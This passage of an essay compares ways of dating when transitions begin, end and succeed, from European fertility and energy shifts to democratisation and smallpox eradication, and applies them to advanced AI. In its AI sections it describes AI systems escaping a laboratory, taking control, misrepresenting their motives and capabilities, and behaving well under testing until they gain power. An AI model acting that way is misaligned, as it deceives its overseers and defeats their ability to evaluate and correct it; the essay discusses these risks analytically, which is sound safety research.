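A marker event is useful partly because its date can be checked in historical records. Averaging also loses this advantage, since none of the four events happened in 1480. It is more informative to report the whole span, from 1453 to 1517, and say when each area of life changed.

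The method is least useful while a transition is still going on. Someone who applied it in 1510 would have averaged only the first three events and got 1467. Including Luther's theses would then have made the end of the Middle Ages about 13 years later. An average of the AI events up to 2026 would likewise shift with every later event that people decided to include.

### An alarm for advanced AI

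People chose all these markers in hindsight. In 1971 no one could have known that a new chip would come to mark the start of an era. To prepare for a transition, people need an event that they all recognise when it happens and interpret the same way. *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, a 2017 essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, argues that they should not expect one. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies how to make advanced AI safe.

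He began with a 1968 experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley, who asked students to complete a questionnaire in a room that slowly filled with smoke. Students who were alone responded 75% of the time. Of eight groups of three, five did nothing, even when the smoke made them cough. Students sitting with two actors who pretended not to care responded only 10% of the time. The usual explanation is that each person tries to look calm while checking how the others react, so everyone sees calm faces and concludes that there is no emergency.

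Yudkowsky thinks a fire alarm helps because it creates common knowledge. Everyone hears it and knows that the others have heard it, so nobody looks foolish for leaving. This works even though an alarm is weaker evidence of a fire than smoke under a door, since most alarms are false. He thinks that AI has no equivalent, and that people who say it is too early to work on AI safety are waiting for an event they have never specified. If they had a real plan to wait, he argues, they could produce a schedule of what to do and how long before AGI to start. MIRI's *October 2017 Newsletter* (2017) quotes a passage in which he expected that, at best, they would act too late to help much.

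The record since then partly supports him. *What is an "AGI fire alarm"?* lists feats that many people once proposed as signs that AGI was near, including winning at chess and Go, passing the Turing test and creating art. AI systems have achieved them, but people still did not generally agree that AGI was imminent. That lack of agreement was a mistake only if AGI really was near. People were right not to be alarmed when computers won at chess, because decades passed before computers could hold a useful conversation.

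Katja Grace (2021) of AI Impacts, which studies the future of AI, replied that real fire alarms don't work the way Yudkowsky describes. In a filmed repeat of the smoke experiment, a person surrounded by calm actors stayed in the room even though a fire alarm was also ringing. She suspects that alarms help mostly by alerting people who haven't noticed the fire, such as those asleep. They can also work because an authority has told people to leave when they hear one. People write such rules long before any fire, when being cautious isn't embarrassing.

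Her most useful point is that people build fire alarms, and AI may lack one only because nobody has built it. An institution could choose a sign in advance and require a response to it, rather than wait for an event so dramatic that everyone draws the same conclusion.

Grace also doubts that people need an alarm. Concern usually grows in steps, as evidence accumulates and a few people risk looking silly. She cites the ozone layer, which a small group of scientists worried about before the US National Academy of Sciences published a report in 1976. That report seems to have prompted several countries to ban the chemicals responsible. Even the atomic bombing of Hiroshima, the closest to a natural alarm on her list, did not produce an immediate common response, as Japan had not surrendered when the second bomb fell three days later.

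Yudkowsky could accept nearly all of this and still keep his conclusion. Grace shows that groups can act without an alarm, but not that they usually act in time. In one of her own examples, Covid, people disagreed throughout about how much caution was reasonable. Whether groups act in time on AI depends on how many years pass between the first clear signs and the point at which it is too late, which neither Yudkowsky nor Grace can know.

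The public incidents of 2026 did not create the common knowledge that Yudkowsky had in mind. Prominent experts openly disagreed after the break-in at Hugging Face and again after Musk's announcement in November, which is enough to rule out common knowledge because it has to be public. The break-in resembles what *What is an “AGI fire alarm”?* calls a warning shot, an alarming failure such as an AI trying to escape from a laboratory. A fire alarm, by contrast, would be an achievement that people had already agreed to treat as a sign of AGI.

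The incidents gave worried people specific examples to cite, which is how Grace expects concern to grow. Showing that they changed anyone's decisions is harder, and Amodei denied that any incident led to Anthropic's training delay.

Anthropic's threshold for doubled AI progress is closer to the kind of alarm Grace describes because the company wrote the threshold down before the event, but meeting it did not require Anthropic to stop.

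## Deciding when a transition is complete

Anthropic and METR could apply the doubling threshold without knowing how good AI will eventually become, because a start only has to differ from what came before it. To call a transition complete, people also need to know where it ends. The family moving house can tell when they have finished because they know how many boxes they own. Similarly, demographers and energy historians often know both the level before a change and the level after it.

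### Falling birth rates

In the demographic transition, a country's birth and death rates each fall from a high plateau to a lower one, fluctuating around both. Ansley Coale, the demographer who led Princeton University's study of the fertility decline in Europe, dated the start of the decline to when the fertility of married women had fallen 10% below its old plateau. The 10% threshold is a convention, but it is large enough to exclude most ordinary fluctuations.

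Coale's rule gives a slightly late date. Delventhal, Fernández-Villaverde and Guner (2024), in *Demographic Transitions Across Time and Space*, estimate that the average fertility decline starts from about 43 births a year per 1,000 people and proceeds at about 0.5 a year. At that speed a 10% fall takes nearly nine years. (This is only a rough guide, since Coale measured births to married women.)

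A common end point for a demographic transition is replacement fertility, the number of children per woman at which each generation is as large as the one before. Demographers can calculate it in advance from death rates and the ratio of boys to girls at birth, instead of choosing a number. The usual figure is 2.1, but Fernández-Villaverde and Guner (2026), in *Demographic Transitions*, consider 2.2 more appropriate for the world as a whole.

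Fertility often keeps falling after it reaches replacement. Between 2010 and 2023 it fell from 1.69 to 1.00 children per woman in China, from 1.86 to 1.28 in Finland and from 1.23 to 0.72 in South Korea. If a transition began at six children per woman and ended at 2.1, a fall to 0.72 would make it 135% complete. Replacement is still a useful threshold, because below it a generation no longer replaces itself. But parents have no particular reason to keep fertility at that level, and the population can go on growing for years after fertility reaches it because so many people are still of childbearing age.

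Delventhal and colleagues look for the new plateau instead. They collected birth and death rates for 186 countries, the earliest from 1541 and the latest from 2016. They describe each rate with a flat line, a straight decline and a second flat line. If the decline begins in year τ₁ and ends in year τ₂, the rate in any year t between them is

y = old level + (new level − old level) · (t − τ₁)/(τ₂ − τ₁)

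They search for the best-fitting dates and levels the way analysts search for a trend break. They also fit versions without one or both plateaus, because many series are too short to show both. They accept a more complicated version only if it fits significantly better.

This method can wrongly identify a pause as the end of a transition. Delventhal and colleagues therefore reject an end date for the fertility decline if the birth rate is still above 20 per 1,000 people and the date falls within the last 20 years of the data. They reject any end date at which the rate is above 25. Demographers broadly agree that the birth rate keeps falling until it is near 10, so even this method relies on outside knowledge of roughly where the decline should end.

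By these rules, 175 of the 186 countries had completed the fall in death rates, but only 80 had completed the fall in birth rates. The method detected the start of a fall in birth rates in every country except Chad.

| Country | Fall in the birth rate | Length |
|---|---|---|
| France | 1763–1939 | 176 years |
| Great Britain | 1885–1937 | 52 years |
| Denmark | 1886–1982 | 96 years |
| Spain | 1890–1999 | 109 years |
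| Brazil | 1957–2010 | 53 years |
| Iran | 1984–1999 | 15 years |
| Argentina | From 1862 | Unfinished in 2016 |

The estimated dates of old transitions are fairly stable. In their 2026 update, Fernández-Villaverde and Guner changed Great Britain's dates to 1884–1939 and moved the end of Denmark's transition by one year. The dates of recent transitions are less certain. The 2024 estimates put the end of the fertility decline at 1996 in South Korea and 2005 in China, but fertility in both countries dropped steeply after 2010, so the apparent plateaus were probably pauses in the decline.

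Lists of completed transitions also exaggerate how fast recent ones are. Fernández-Villaverde and Guner find that completed fertility transitions took more than 150 years if they began before 1870 and about ten if they began after 1990. But slow transitions that began after 1990 are missing from the list because they haven't finished yet. To reduce this bias, they also calculated how long each country, including those still in transition, would take to lose 20 births per 1,000 people at its own rate of decline. Later transitions are still clearly faster on this measure. Judging the speed of AI by the jobs it has already taken over will produce the same bias towards quick cases.

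### When a new fuel has taken over

Energy researchers usually measure a transition by a fuel's share of the supply, but they disagree about which shares to use. In Scientific American's *A Global Transition to Renewable Energy Will Take Many Decades*, the energy historian Vaclav Smil counts from when a fuel reaches 5% of the supply to when it becomes dominant. Coal reached 5% of the world's energy around 1840 and, according to IHS Markit, 50% around 1900, which gives a transition of about 60 years.

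Smil also uses a threshold of 25%. Encyclopédie de l'énergie's *The energy transition* reports his estimate that coal took more than a hundred years to reach it. The same page gives coal's share as 19% in 1870 and 47% in 1900, so coal must have passed 25% around 1876, 36 years after it passed 5%. The two figures are compatible if the longer one starts from coal's early use. For oil, Penn State's *Energy Transitions* gives about 50 years from the first commercial production to 10% of the market and another 30 to reach 25%. The transition to oil therefore took about 80 years if counted from the first commercial production, or 30 if counted from 10% of the market.

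*Apples, oranges, and consistent comparisons of the temporal dynamics of energy transitions* (Grubler, Wilson and Nemet, 2016) measures the time a technology takes to go from 10% to 90% of the market. The table applies several rules to coal. The figures for England and Wales come from the Environment & Society Portal's *Energy Transitions in History*, which gives coal's share as 10% in 1560, 35% in 1660, 64% in 1760 and 93% in 1860. Values between those years are linear interpolations.

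| Rule | World | England and Wales |
|---|---|---|
| 5% to 25% | 36 years | Began before 1560 |
| 5% to 50% | 60 years | Began before 1560 |
| 10% to 25% | 21 years | 60 years |
| 10% to 50% | 45 years | 152 years |
| 10% to 90% | Never completed | 290 years |

The world never completed the transition by the last rule because coal's share never rose much above 50% before oil began to replace it, as Breakthrough Institute's *Has There Really Never Been An Energy Transition?* points out. One could instead treat coal's 55% share in 1910 as the ceiling, the final level the series approaches. Coal's share took about 62 years to rise from 10% to 90% of that ceiling, but nobody in 1870 could have known that it would stop rising at 55%.

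The result also depends on whether researchers measure a stock, such as all the cars on the road, or a flow, such as the cars sold this year. Grubler and colleagues report that flex-fuel cars, which run on petrol or ethanol, made up 90% of new car sales in Brazil in 2009 but only 40% of registered cars in 2010, and ethanol supplied 18% of the energy used in road transport. When Anthropic reports that AI wrote 80% of its new code, that figure also measures a flow, and AI's share of all the code the company runs could be much lower.

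### The 10%-to-90% time of an S-curve

New technologies often spread along an S-curve, slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as they run out of new users. The simplest version is the logistic curve:

x(t) = K / (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀)))

Here K is the ceiling, t₀ is the date at which the series reaches half of it, and k is the growth rate at the beginning, when the ceiling is still far away. Let f be the completed fraction, x/K. Rearranging the equation gives

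f/(1 − f) = e^(k(t − t₀)), so t = t₀ + ln(f/(1 − f))/k

At 90%, f/(1 − f) is 9, and at 10% it is 1/9. The time between them is therefore

(ln 9 − ln(1/9))/k = ln(81)/k ≈ 4.39/k

If k is 0.2, which means initial growth of about 22% a year, the transition takes 22 years. The same curve gives very different lengths for other pairs of thresholds.

| Thresholds | Length when k = 0.2 |
|---|---|
| 10% to 25% | 5.5 years |
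| 5% to 25% | 9 years |
| 10% to 50% | 11 years |
| 1% to 25% | 17.5 years |
| 10% to 90% | 22 years |
| 1% to 50% | 23 years |
| 1% to 99% | 46 years |

Benjamin Sovacool, an energy researcher, had collected examples of rapid energy transitions. Grubler and colleagues replied that he had halved the transitions' lengths by stopping at 25%, when the historical studies he cited stopped at 50%. They were right that the comparison was unfair, but on a logistic curve, stopping at 25% instead of 50% halves the length only if measurement starts at 10%. If it starts at 1%, the transition is shortened by about a quarter.

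### The unknown ceiling

All these calculations require a value for K, the ceiling. Suppose that some measure of technology stands at 90. If the ceiling is 100, the transition is 90% complete. If the ceiling is 1,000, the transition is 9% complete and, with k at 0.2, will take about another 23 years to reach 90%.

The growth rate contains some information about the ceiling. On a logistic curve, growth slows as the series rises:

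g = k(1 − x/K), so K = x/(1 − g/k)

If x is 90 and k is 20% a year, current growth of 2% implies a ceiling of 100, growth of 18% implies 900, and growth of 19% implies 1,800. So early in a transition, an error of one percentage point in the growth rate can double the estimated ceiling. The formula also assumes that the series follows a single S-curve, but a new invention can start another just as the first levels off.

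A system that scored 100% on Hendrycks and colleagues' measure could still improve, because the maximum score is only a limit of the test. No one knows how far advanced technology as a whole can improve.

### Technological maturity

One response is to define completion by the limits of what is physically possible. Nick Bostrom uses "technological maturity" for a state in which a civilisation has nearly as much productive power and control over nature as it could ever have. In *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom (2009) proposed a reason to expect something similar. His Technological Completion Conjecture holds that if scientific and technological development doesn't effectively cease, people will obtain "all important basic capabilities that could be obtained through some possible technology".

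Bostrom compares research to pouring sand into a large box. The sand piles up first wherever people pour it, but if they keep pouring, it eventually fills the whole box. Similarly, research funding affects which capabilities come first, but not which ones people end up with. He says the conjecture could be false if some capability is physically possible but too difficult to achieve however long people try, or if it depends on a technology that people could develop but never do, even though research continues elsewhere.

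EA Forum's *Technological completion conjecture* summarises the claim as covering all capabilities that the laws of physics allow. This summary leaves out the words "important" and "basic", so a single trivial gadget that no one bothered to invent would refute it. If the words are kept, somebody has to decide which capabilities are important.

If a transition is complete only when technology is mature, researchers can show that it is unfinished but can hardly show that it is over. Bostrom thinks they can sometimes establish, from known physical laws and computer simulations, that a machine nobody can yet build is possible. One such machine is enough to prove that technology is not mature. Proving that it is mature would take a complete list of possible technologies. A century without new capabilities wouldn't settle the question, because every possible capability might already have been achieved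 or the remaining ones might be too hard to develop. The conjecture also gives no date by which technology should be mature.

Technological maturity has one advantage over the other criteria, in that it doesn't depend on anyone's choice of indicator or on the order in which inventions arrive. But Bostrom stresses that people may obtain a capability and never use it, so reaching maturity wouldn't show that society had finished changing or had changed for the better.

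### A new steady growth rate

Robin Hanson's work suggests that a transition ends when growth settles at a new rate, even if output never stops rising. Hanson described economic history as a sequence of growth modes, periods in which output grows at a roughly constant rate. He estimated that output doubled about every 250,000 years among hunter-gatherers, every 900 years under farming and every 15 years under industry. Bostrom cites him in a shorter essay, also called *The Future of Humanity*, when noting that the doubling time of the world economy has fallen drastically several times.

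The logistic formula also gives the length of such a transition. Suppose the economy consists of an old part that grows at rate g₁ and a new part that grows at a higher rate g₂:

Y = A·e^(g₁t) + B·e^(g₂t)

If w is the new part's share of output, then w/(1 − w) = (B/A)·e^((g₂ − g₁)t), so w follows a logistic curve with k = g₂ − g₁ and a ceiling of 100%. Total growth is g₁ + w(g₂ − g₁), so the growth rate has moved 10% of the way from g₁ to g₂ when w is 10%, and 90% of the way when w is 90%. Going from 10% to 90% takes ln(81)/(g₂ − g₁). This is about 97 years with Hanson's doubling times for farming and industry, and about 19 years for a change from 3% growth to the 30% that writers on explosive growth often use.

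This criterion suits historians, because it covers the whole economy and they can see both growth rates. It is much harder to use soon after a transition. If yearly growth has a standard deviation of two percentage points, an observer needs two periods of 32 years each to show that their average growth rates match to within one point. (The standard error of the difference is 2·√(2/32), or half a point, and the usual margin is two standard errors.) In Hanson's account, each mode lasts only while output grows a few hundredfold, or eight or nine doublings. If the next mode doubled output every three months, it could end in little more than two years.

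The number of modes is also uncertain. Hanson found that three modes and a sum of four exponentials both fitted his data well. Growth might also never settle, as in Toby Ord's example where it speeds up for ever without becoming infinite. The transition would then have no end by this criterion.

### One task or one sector

People can avoid most of these difficulties by naming a task or sector. The technology's share of it then has a ceiling of 100% by definition, and a statistician can check whether that share has reached 90%. For translation, the criterion could be that AI produces at least 90% of the words the European Union's institutions publish in translation each year, with no human translator involved. This would measure how much AI is used as well as what it is able to do.

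A share also doesn't show whether the people who did the work before are doing less of it. If cheap translation made the institutions publish ten times as many words, AI could produce 90% of them while human translators produced as many as ever. Similarly, oil overtook coal as the world's largest energy source in the 1960s, but IHS Markit reports that global coal consumption has tripled since then. A criterion for the end of human translation, or of coal use, therefore needs an absolute quantity as well as a share.

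The main drawback of a narrow criterion is that we may learn little from it about society as a whole. Grubler and colleagues compared transport technologies in the United States and the Soviet Union, using the time from 10% to 90%.

| What changed | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Other locomotives replaced steam ones | 12 years | 13 years |
| Railways upgraded their tracks | 26 years | 27 years |
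| The railway network grew (first expansion) | 54 years | 37 years |
| All transport networks grew | 80 years | 80 years |

The two countries had very different economic systems, but in both, replacing locomotives on existing tracks took much less time than building the networks. An AI system that replaces another program on an office computer is like the new locomotive. The speed of that replacement does not show how long companies, schools and courts will take to reorganise.

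A wider criterion could combine many narrow ones. Jovanovic and Rousseau dated the start of the electricity era to when electricity reached a 1% share in the median sector, and the same method could date the end of an AI transition to when AI reached a 90% share. The list of sectors would have to stay fixed, or new kinds of work could keep the median below 90% indefinitely. Even then, meeting the criterion would show only that AI had taken over most existing work in at least half of the listed sectors. This is a much weaker claim than saying that technological maturity had been reached, but people alive today might be able to check it.

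### Reversals and how long a result must hold

A technology's share can cross a threshold and later cross back. Smil (2020), in *Energy Transitions*, calculates that fossil fuels supplied 89.8% of the world's commercial energy in 2000, 90.1% in 2010 and 90.5% in 2018. If the start of the move away from fossil fuels required a 10% share for other sources, the world met the condition in 2000 but not in 2010. The choice of accounting method changes the share by more than this reversal did. Other ways of comparing electricity with fuel, and of counting firewood, put the non-fossil share in 2018 at 15% or 20% instead of 9.5%.

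Requiring a result to hold for several years guards against such reversals. Suppose that AI's true share of some task is stuck at 89%, and that yearly measurements vary around it with a standard deviation of one point. The chance that at least one of 20 measurements reaches 90% is about 97%. Requiring measurements of at least 90% for three years in a row lowers the chance of a false verdict to about 6%. Errors in real data often last several years, for example because a survey keeps using the same faulty method, so three years may be too few.

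A five-year requirement delays the verdict by about five years, although an observer can still date completion to the first of those years. The delay matters far more to someone whose contract or pension depends on the verdict than to a historian.

No holding period can guarantee that a change is permanent. Coal supplied 93% of the energy in England and Wales in 1860 and supplies very little now, but it is natural to say that the shift to coal was complete for several generations before another transition undid it. By contrast, if companies gave a task to AI for three years and then gave it back to people, many observers would call that a failed experiment. A holding period separates these two cases, and people should set it before they know which case applies.

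## Defining success separately from completion

A holding period can show that a change has lasted, but not that it turned out well. After 1974, dozens of countries began to replace dictatorships with elected governments, and political scientists had to distinguish whether each country had finished becoming a democracy from whether the democracy would survive.

### Completed and consolidated democracies

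Juan Linz and Alfred Stepan gave each question its own definition. In The Immanent Frame's *Tunisia’s election* (2011), Stepan lists their four conditions for a completed transition:

- Political groups agree on procedures well enough to produce an elected government.
- A government comes to power as the direct result of a free and popular vote.
- That government has the authority in practice to make new policies.
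- The executive, legislature and courts do not have to share power by law with another body, such as the army or a religious authority.

An observer can check all four conditions on a given day. In December 2011, Stepan judged that Egypt met none of them and that Tunisia was within days of meeting all four. He already called Tunisia the first completed democratic transition of the Arab Spring.

The French commentator Jean Daniel had described the same Tunisian elections as a "counter-revolution". Ennahda, a party rooted in Islam, had won 40% of the seats, and Stepan thought Daniel was comparing Tunisia with the strict French secularism of 1905. Neither man disputed the election results, but Stepan was asking whether Tunisia had become a democracy, and Daniel whether it was becoming the kind of democracy he wanted.

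For a democracy to be consolidated, Linz and Stepan's *Toward Consolidated Democracies* further requires that it has become "the only game in town" in three respects. In behaviour, no significant group seriously tries to overthrow it or to break away from the state by violence. In attitudes, an overwhelming majority believe, even during a severe crisis, that any political change must come through democratic procedures. Constitutionally, everyone is used to settling conflicts by established rules and expects that anyone who breaks them will suffer for it and probably fail.

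On this account, a country must complete its transition before its democracy can be consolidated. Chile had not completed its transition by 1996, despite free elections, because the army and other holdovers from the dictatorship still limited what elected governments could decide. In *Tunisia's Transition and the Twin Tolerations* (2012), Stepan credited Tunisia with a completed transition but "not yet a consolidation of democracy". In July 2021 President Kais Saied suspended parliament, and he later ruled by decree. This does not refute the claim that Tunisia had completed its transition in 2011, because that claim was not about how long the result would last.

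#### Two peaceful handovers

In *The Third Wave*, Samuel Huntington proposed a simpler test of consolidation, called the two-turnover test. The party that wins the first election after a dictatorship must lose a later one and hand over power peacefully, and the new winners must then do the same. This shows that two rival groups of leaders will give up office when they lose, and that voters respond to bad government by replacing the rulers rather than the system.

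The test needs only public records, but a healthy democracy can fail it because voters may keep re-electing a government they like. By Huntington's reckoning, the United States did not clearly pass until 1840, and Japan, which everyone regarded as a democracy, had not had even one turnover since the Second World War. Spain had not passed by 1990 either, although 85% of Spaniards in 1983 considered democracy the best system for their country.

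A democracy might also pass the test and then collapse. *Democratization in the Middle East*, an article about Turkey, says that the country changed governments three times between 1973 and 1980, the year its democracy broke down. Huntington counted differently and found that Turkey had several first turnovers but never a second. In a parliament with many parties, a government can fall because a coalition breaks up, without losing an election. Turkey is therefore a doubtful counterexample to the test as Huntington wrote it, though it clearly shows how much the result depends on what counts as a turnover.

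#### O'Donnell's objection

The political scientist Guillermo O'Donnell (1996), in *Another Institutionalization*, objected to the word "consolidated" and saw little to gain from attaching it to something that will "probably though not certainly endure". The word includes a forecast, although it sounds like a description of the present.

O'Donnell also showed how poorly scholars could apply the concept of consolidation. One leading book gave three different dates for when Greek democracy became consolidated. Its tests for separating southern Europe from Latin America included continued support for democracy during extreme economic hardship. But Argentina, Brazil and Bolivia had kept that support through much deeper recessions than southern Europe's. Scholars treated Italy, India and Japan as consolidated even though patronage and personal favours often overrode official rules. These democracies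 seemed to qualify because they had lasted a long time.

The objection is a good reason to distrust the label, but the observations behind it are still useful. Pollsters can ask whether people would accept a coup, and historians can count the attempts. O'Donnell's own definition of democracy includes a general expectation that fair elections will continue indefinitely. That people hold this expectation is a fact about the present, even though the expectation may turn out to be wrong. An observer can report such facts and separately estimate the probability that the democracy will survive for, say, another 20 years.

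Lasting is also only one kind of success. In the final years of Spain's dictatorship, unemployment averaged about 3% and the economy grew by about 7% a year. In the early years of democracy, unemployment rose to 20% and growth fell below 2%. Someone who judged the transition by jobs would have called it a failure, even though support for democracy was rising. Huntington thought that for a democracy to last, people had to learn that it solves the problem of tyranny "but not necessarily" any other.

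### Certifying the end of smallpox

The campaign against smallpox had a testable criterion for success. The World Health Organization (WHO) defined eradication as the end of clinical illness caused by the smallpox virus. *The Certification of Eradication*, a chapter in the history of the campaign, states that in countries that actively searched for the disease, "at least 2 years should have elapsed after the last known case" before experts could consider it probable that transmission had stopped. Well-defined, contained outbreaks from abroad did not restart the two-year period.

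| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 October 1977 | The last naturally occurring case of endemic smallpox appears in Somalia |
| 26 October 1979 | Experts certify eradication in the Horn of Africa, exactly two years later |
| 9 December 1979 | A global commission certifies the last two countries, China and Cambodia |
| 8 May 1980 | The World Health Assembly declares smallpox eradicated |

The two-year period was arbitrary, and the meeting that adopted it in 1967 hardly discussed it. Experience later supported it. In Brazil, Indonesia and Nigeria, health workers found outbreaks up to 34 weeks after they thought transmission had ended, about a third of the required period. After eradicating the disease in the Indian subcontinent, WHO staff thought one year would be enough where searches were thorough, but they kept the two-year rule to be safe.

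Two years without a case was strong evidence that smallpox was gone, because the virus had no animal reservoir and did not lie dormant in people. Infections without symptoms were rare and did not lead to further cases. Continued spread would have required an unbroken chain of visibly ill people, and health workers were looking for them. In 1978 WHO offered $1,000 to the first person to report a confirmed case. The same criterion would not work for tuberculosis, which can persist in people who show no symptoms.

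The World Health Assembly also accepted that there was no evidence smallpox would return as an endemic disease. Two years without a known case could not have established this claim about the future on their own. It rested on research into the virus and on the investigations carried out during the campaign.

The definition left out the danger from virus kept in laboratories. Some experts wanted to require the destruction of every stock, but nobody could check every laboratory freezer. The criterion was easier to verify because it covered only the spread of the disease. In August 1978, ten months after the last natural case, smallpox broke out in Birmingham, England, where a university laboratory was using the virus for experiments. WHO treated the outbreak like an imported one, so the two-year count continued.

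### Success criteria for advanced AI

Proposed success criteria for a transition to advanced AI range from avoiding the worst disaster to achieving a very good future.

Perhaps the lowest standard for success comes from Yudkowsky's 2022 list of reasons to expect AGI to be lethal. He would accept a powerful AGI with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people if it carried out one engineering task that would prevent anyone else from building an AGI that destroyed the world.

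An observer could see whether the AGI had completed the task and whether a billion people had died. But completing the task without those deaths would not show that the criterion had been met, because a system with a 90% chance of causing them would still avoid them one time in ten. The developers would need good evidence about the risk before they switched the system on.

Bostrom's "OK outcome" is any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe, which means human extinction or the permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. An OK outcome can include terrible events from which people could eventually recover. Nobody would be left to record extinction, and other failures could be hard to recognise, since a bad regime that looked permanent might fall after 200 years. Success could never be final, because a catastrophe might always come later.

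#### Carlsmith's definition of solving alignment

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, starts from two goals, safety and benefits. Safety means avoiding a loss of control, in which AI systems that seek power against their makers' intentions end up dominating the planet, with people sidelined or dead. Benefits means having access to the main good things that superintelligent AI could do. Carlsmith gives different combinations of these results different names.

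| Result | Carlsmith's term |
|---|---|
| AI systems take control | Failing |
| People keep Safety and never build superintelligent AI agents | Avoiding the problem |
| People build such agents and keep Safety, but can't safely use their main beneficial abilities | Handling the problem |
| People build such agents, can safely use those abilities, and have both Safety and Benefits | Solving the problem |

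People are currently avoiding the problem. Carlsmith thinks they should stay open to giving up or delaying some benefits for safety, and he calls any result with Safety but not Benefits a "costly non-failure".

His definition of a solution is deliberately limited. It does not require people to be able to control much more powerful systems later, or to stay safe forever. They might even solve the problem, as he defines it, too late to prevent another developer's AI from taking over. His solution resembles Linz and Stepan's completed transition, which a country can achieve and later lose. He accepts that it sounds odd to solve a problem and then fail at it, but he expects superintelligent help to make the later dangers easier to manage.

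Observers could apply the definition soon after someone built the first superintelligent agents, because it does not depend on the distant future. They would have to establish that the agents were far better than human experts at almost every mental task, and that people could safely obtain the agents' best work. The second part is much harder to check. If an agent designs a mediocre drug, its developers may not know whether it could have done better. Carlsmith's examples of dangerous behaviour include misrepresenting motives and capabilities, so an agent waiting for an opportunity to behave dangerously could look just like a safe one.

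#### Lasting safety and a good future

Toby Ord's "existential security", from his 2020 book *The Precipice*, requires the total risk of existential catastrophe to be low and to stay low. If the risk stays at 10% per century, humanity has only a 12% chance of surviving 20 centuries. If it starts at 10% and halves every century, the chance of surviving indefinitely is about 81%. Measuring the risk in the first century would not distinguish these two futures, because it is 10% in both. An observer would also need evidence that people had built safeguards that could last for many generations.

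The philosopher William MacAskill asks for a good future as well as survival. Suppose that humanity has a 90% chance of surviving, and that the futures in which it survives achieve on average 20% of the value they could have. The expected value is then 18% of the maximum. Making survival certain would raise this to 20%, while doubling the quality of the surviving futures would raise it to 36%. (The numbers are only an illustration, and they treat extinction as having no value.)

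*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), co-written by MacAskill, argues that the outcome depends on more than whether people align AI. Even if AI were perfectly obedient, a small group could use it to seize power, or someone could build new weapons of mass destruction. Governments would also have to decide what rights digital minds should have and who may claim resources in space. The paper predicts that AI will compress a century of technological progress into less than ten years, which would leave little time to correct such decisions.

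| Criterion | What someone would have to observe | Earliest verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky's minimum | Good evidence beforehand that the risk is below 50%, then a completed task without a billion deaths | Soon after the AGI finishes its task |
| Bostrom's OK outcome | No extinction and no permanent loss of potential | Success can never be final |
| Carlsmith's solution | Superintelligent agents whose main abilities people can safely use, and no loss of control so far | When people can first safely use them |
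| Ord's existential security | Low total risk and safeguards that will keep it low | When there is good evidence that the safeguards will last |
| MacAskill's good future | How good life is, compared with how good it could have been | Only after people agree on what makes a future good |

The criteria can't be ranked from weakest to strongest. People could solve alignment in Carlsmith's sense and miss Bostrom's OK outcome a year later, because Carlsmith's criterion doesn't require success to last as long. They could also reach the OK outcome without ever building superintelligent AI, which Carlsmith would call avoiding the problem rather than solving it.

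### What a record without catastrophes can show

Most of these criteria include a claim that something terrible will not happen. The fact that it hasn't happened yet is surprisingly weak evidence for that claim.

Suppose that a catastrophe has the same probability p every year, independently of other years. The chance of n years without one is (1 − p)^n. Statisticians often give a 95% upper bound on p, the value at which such a record would have had only a 5% chance of occurring:

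(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation works for long records because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small.

No catastrophe has ended civilisation in the 81 years from 1945, when people first used nuclear weapons, to 2026. The upper bound is therefore 3/81, or about 3.7% a year. If the risk were that high, the chance of at least one such catastrophe in a century would be 1 − 0.963^100, or about 98%. The record cannot rule out a risk this high, but the actual risk could be close to zero.

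A much longer record would be needed to support a reassuring claim.

| Claim about the risk over the next century | Years without a catastrophe needed to support it |
|---|---|
| Below 50% | About 430 |
| Below 10% | About 2,800 |
| Below 1% | About 30,000 |

Even these figures assume a constant yearly risk, which a transition to advanced technology would probably change. The years since 1945 included no superintelligent AI, so the count would have to start again when such systems arrived. After two quiet years, the exact formula would still allow a yearly risk as high as 78%. WHO could certify smallpox eradication after two years only because it knew so much about how the disease spreads.

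#### Only survivors can count

If 1,000 civilisations each faced a 3.7% yearly risk of destruction and another 1,000 each faced a 0.01% risk, about 47 of the first group and 992 of the second would remain after 81 years. Every surviving civilisation would have a perfect record, including the 47 that had been extremely lucky.

Philosophers disagree about what survivors may conclude from this. On one view, they learn nothing, because anyone able to examine the record was certain to find that their civilisation had survived. On another, survival is evidence of low risk, because low-risk civilisations survive more often. If a survivor who took the second view began by thinking they were equally likely to belong to either group, they would now think they were about 21 times as likely to belong to the safer group as to the riskier one (992/47).

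The second view seems more natural. Someone who survives a firing squad has reason to suspect that the soldiers missed on purpose, even though only a survivor could wonder about it. But the 3.7% calculation already uses survival as evidence, and on the first view the record since 1945 gives no upper bound.

### Better evidence than a quiet record

Studying near misses is one way to learn more, because they leave survivors. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* implies that there has been more than one nuclear close call per decade. But counting them is not enough. If m close calls occurred in n years and none ended in catastrophe, their yearly rate was m/n, and the upper bound on the chance that each would end in catastrophe was about 3/m. Multiplying the two again gives an upper bound on the yearly risk of about 3/n. With ten close calls since 1945, that bound is still 3.7%.

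To improve on that figure, investigators have to find out how close each event came to disaster. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the Soviet officer Vasily Arkhipov persuaded his captain not to launch a nuclear torpedo. If another officer would probably have agreed to the launch, the crisis was much more dangerous than its peaceful ending suggests. Near misses can therefore raise or lower the estimated risk.

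Records that don't depend on human survival avoid survivor bias. The Moon's craters, for example, are evidence of how often large asteroids pass through this part of the solar system, whatever happened to life on Earth. Mammal species typically last about a million years, which suggests a natural extinction risk of roughly 0.01% per century. Neither record helps much in estimating the risk from AI, since no other mammal species has built it.

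AI systems can at least be tested many times. If a system completes 30,000 independent trials without a dangerous failure, the same formula gives an upper bound of 0.01% per trial. At that rate, a system that performed a million similar tasks a day could still fail dangerously about 100 times a day. The bound also applies only if the tests resemble real use. Unlike the smallpox virus, an AI system might recognise that it was being tested and behave well until it had more power.

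The closest equivalent to the smallpox evidence would be knowledge of why a dangerous failure couldn't happen, or why people would notice it in time. For instance, researchers might learn to identify a system's goals from its internal workings, and confirm that the method works on systems they had deliberately given harmful goals. That could help show that one system meets Carlsmith's criterion. Ord's criterion would require similar evidence about all other serious dangers and the institutions responsible for controlling them.

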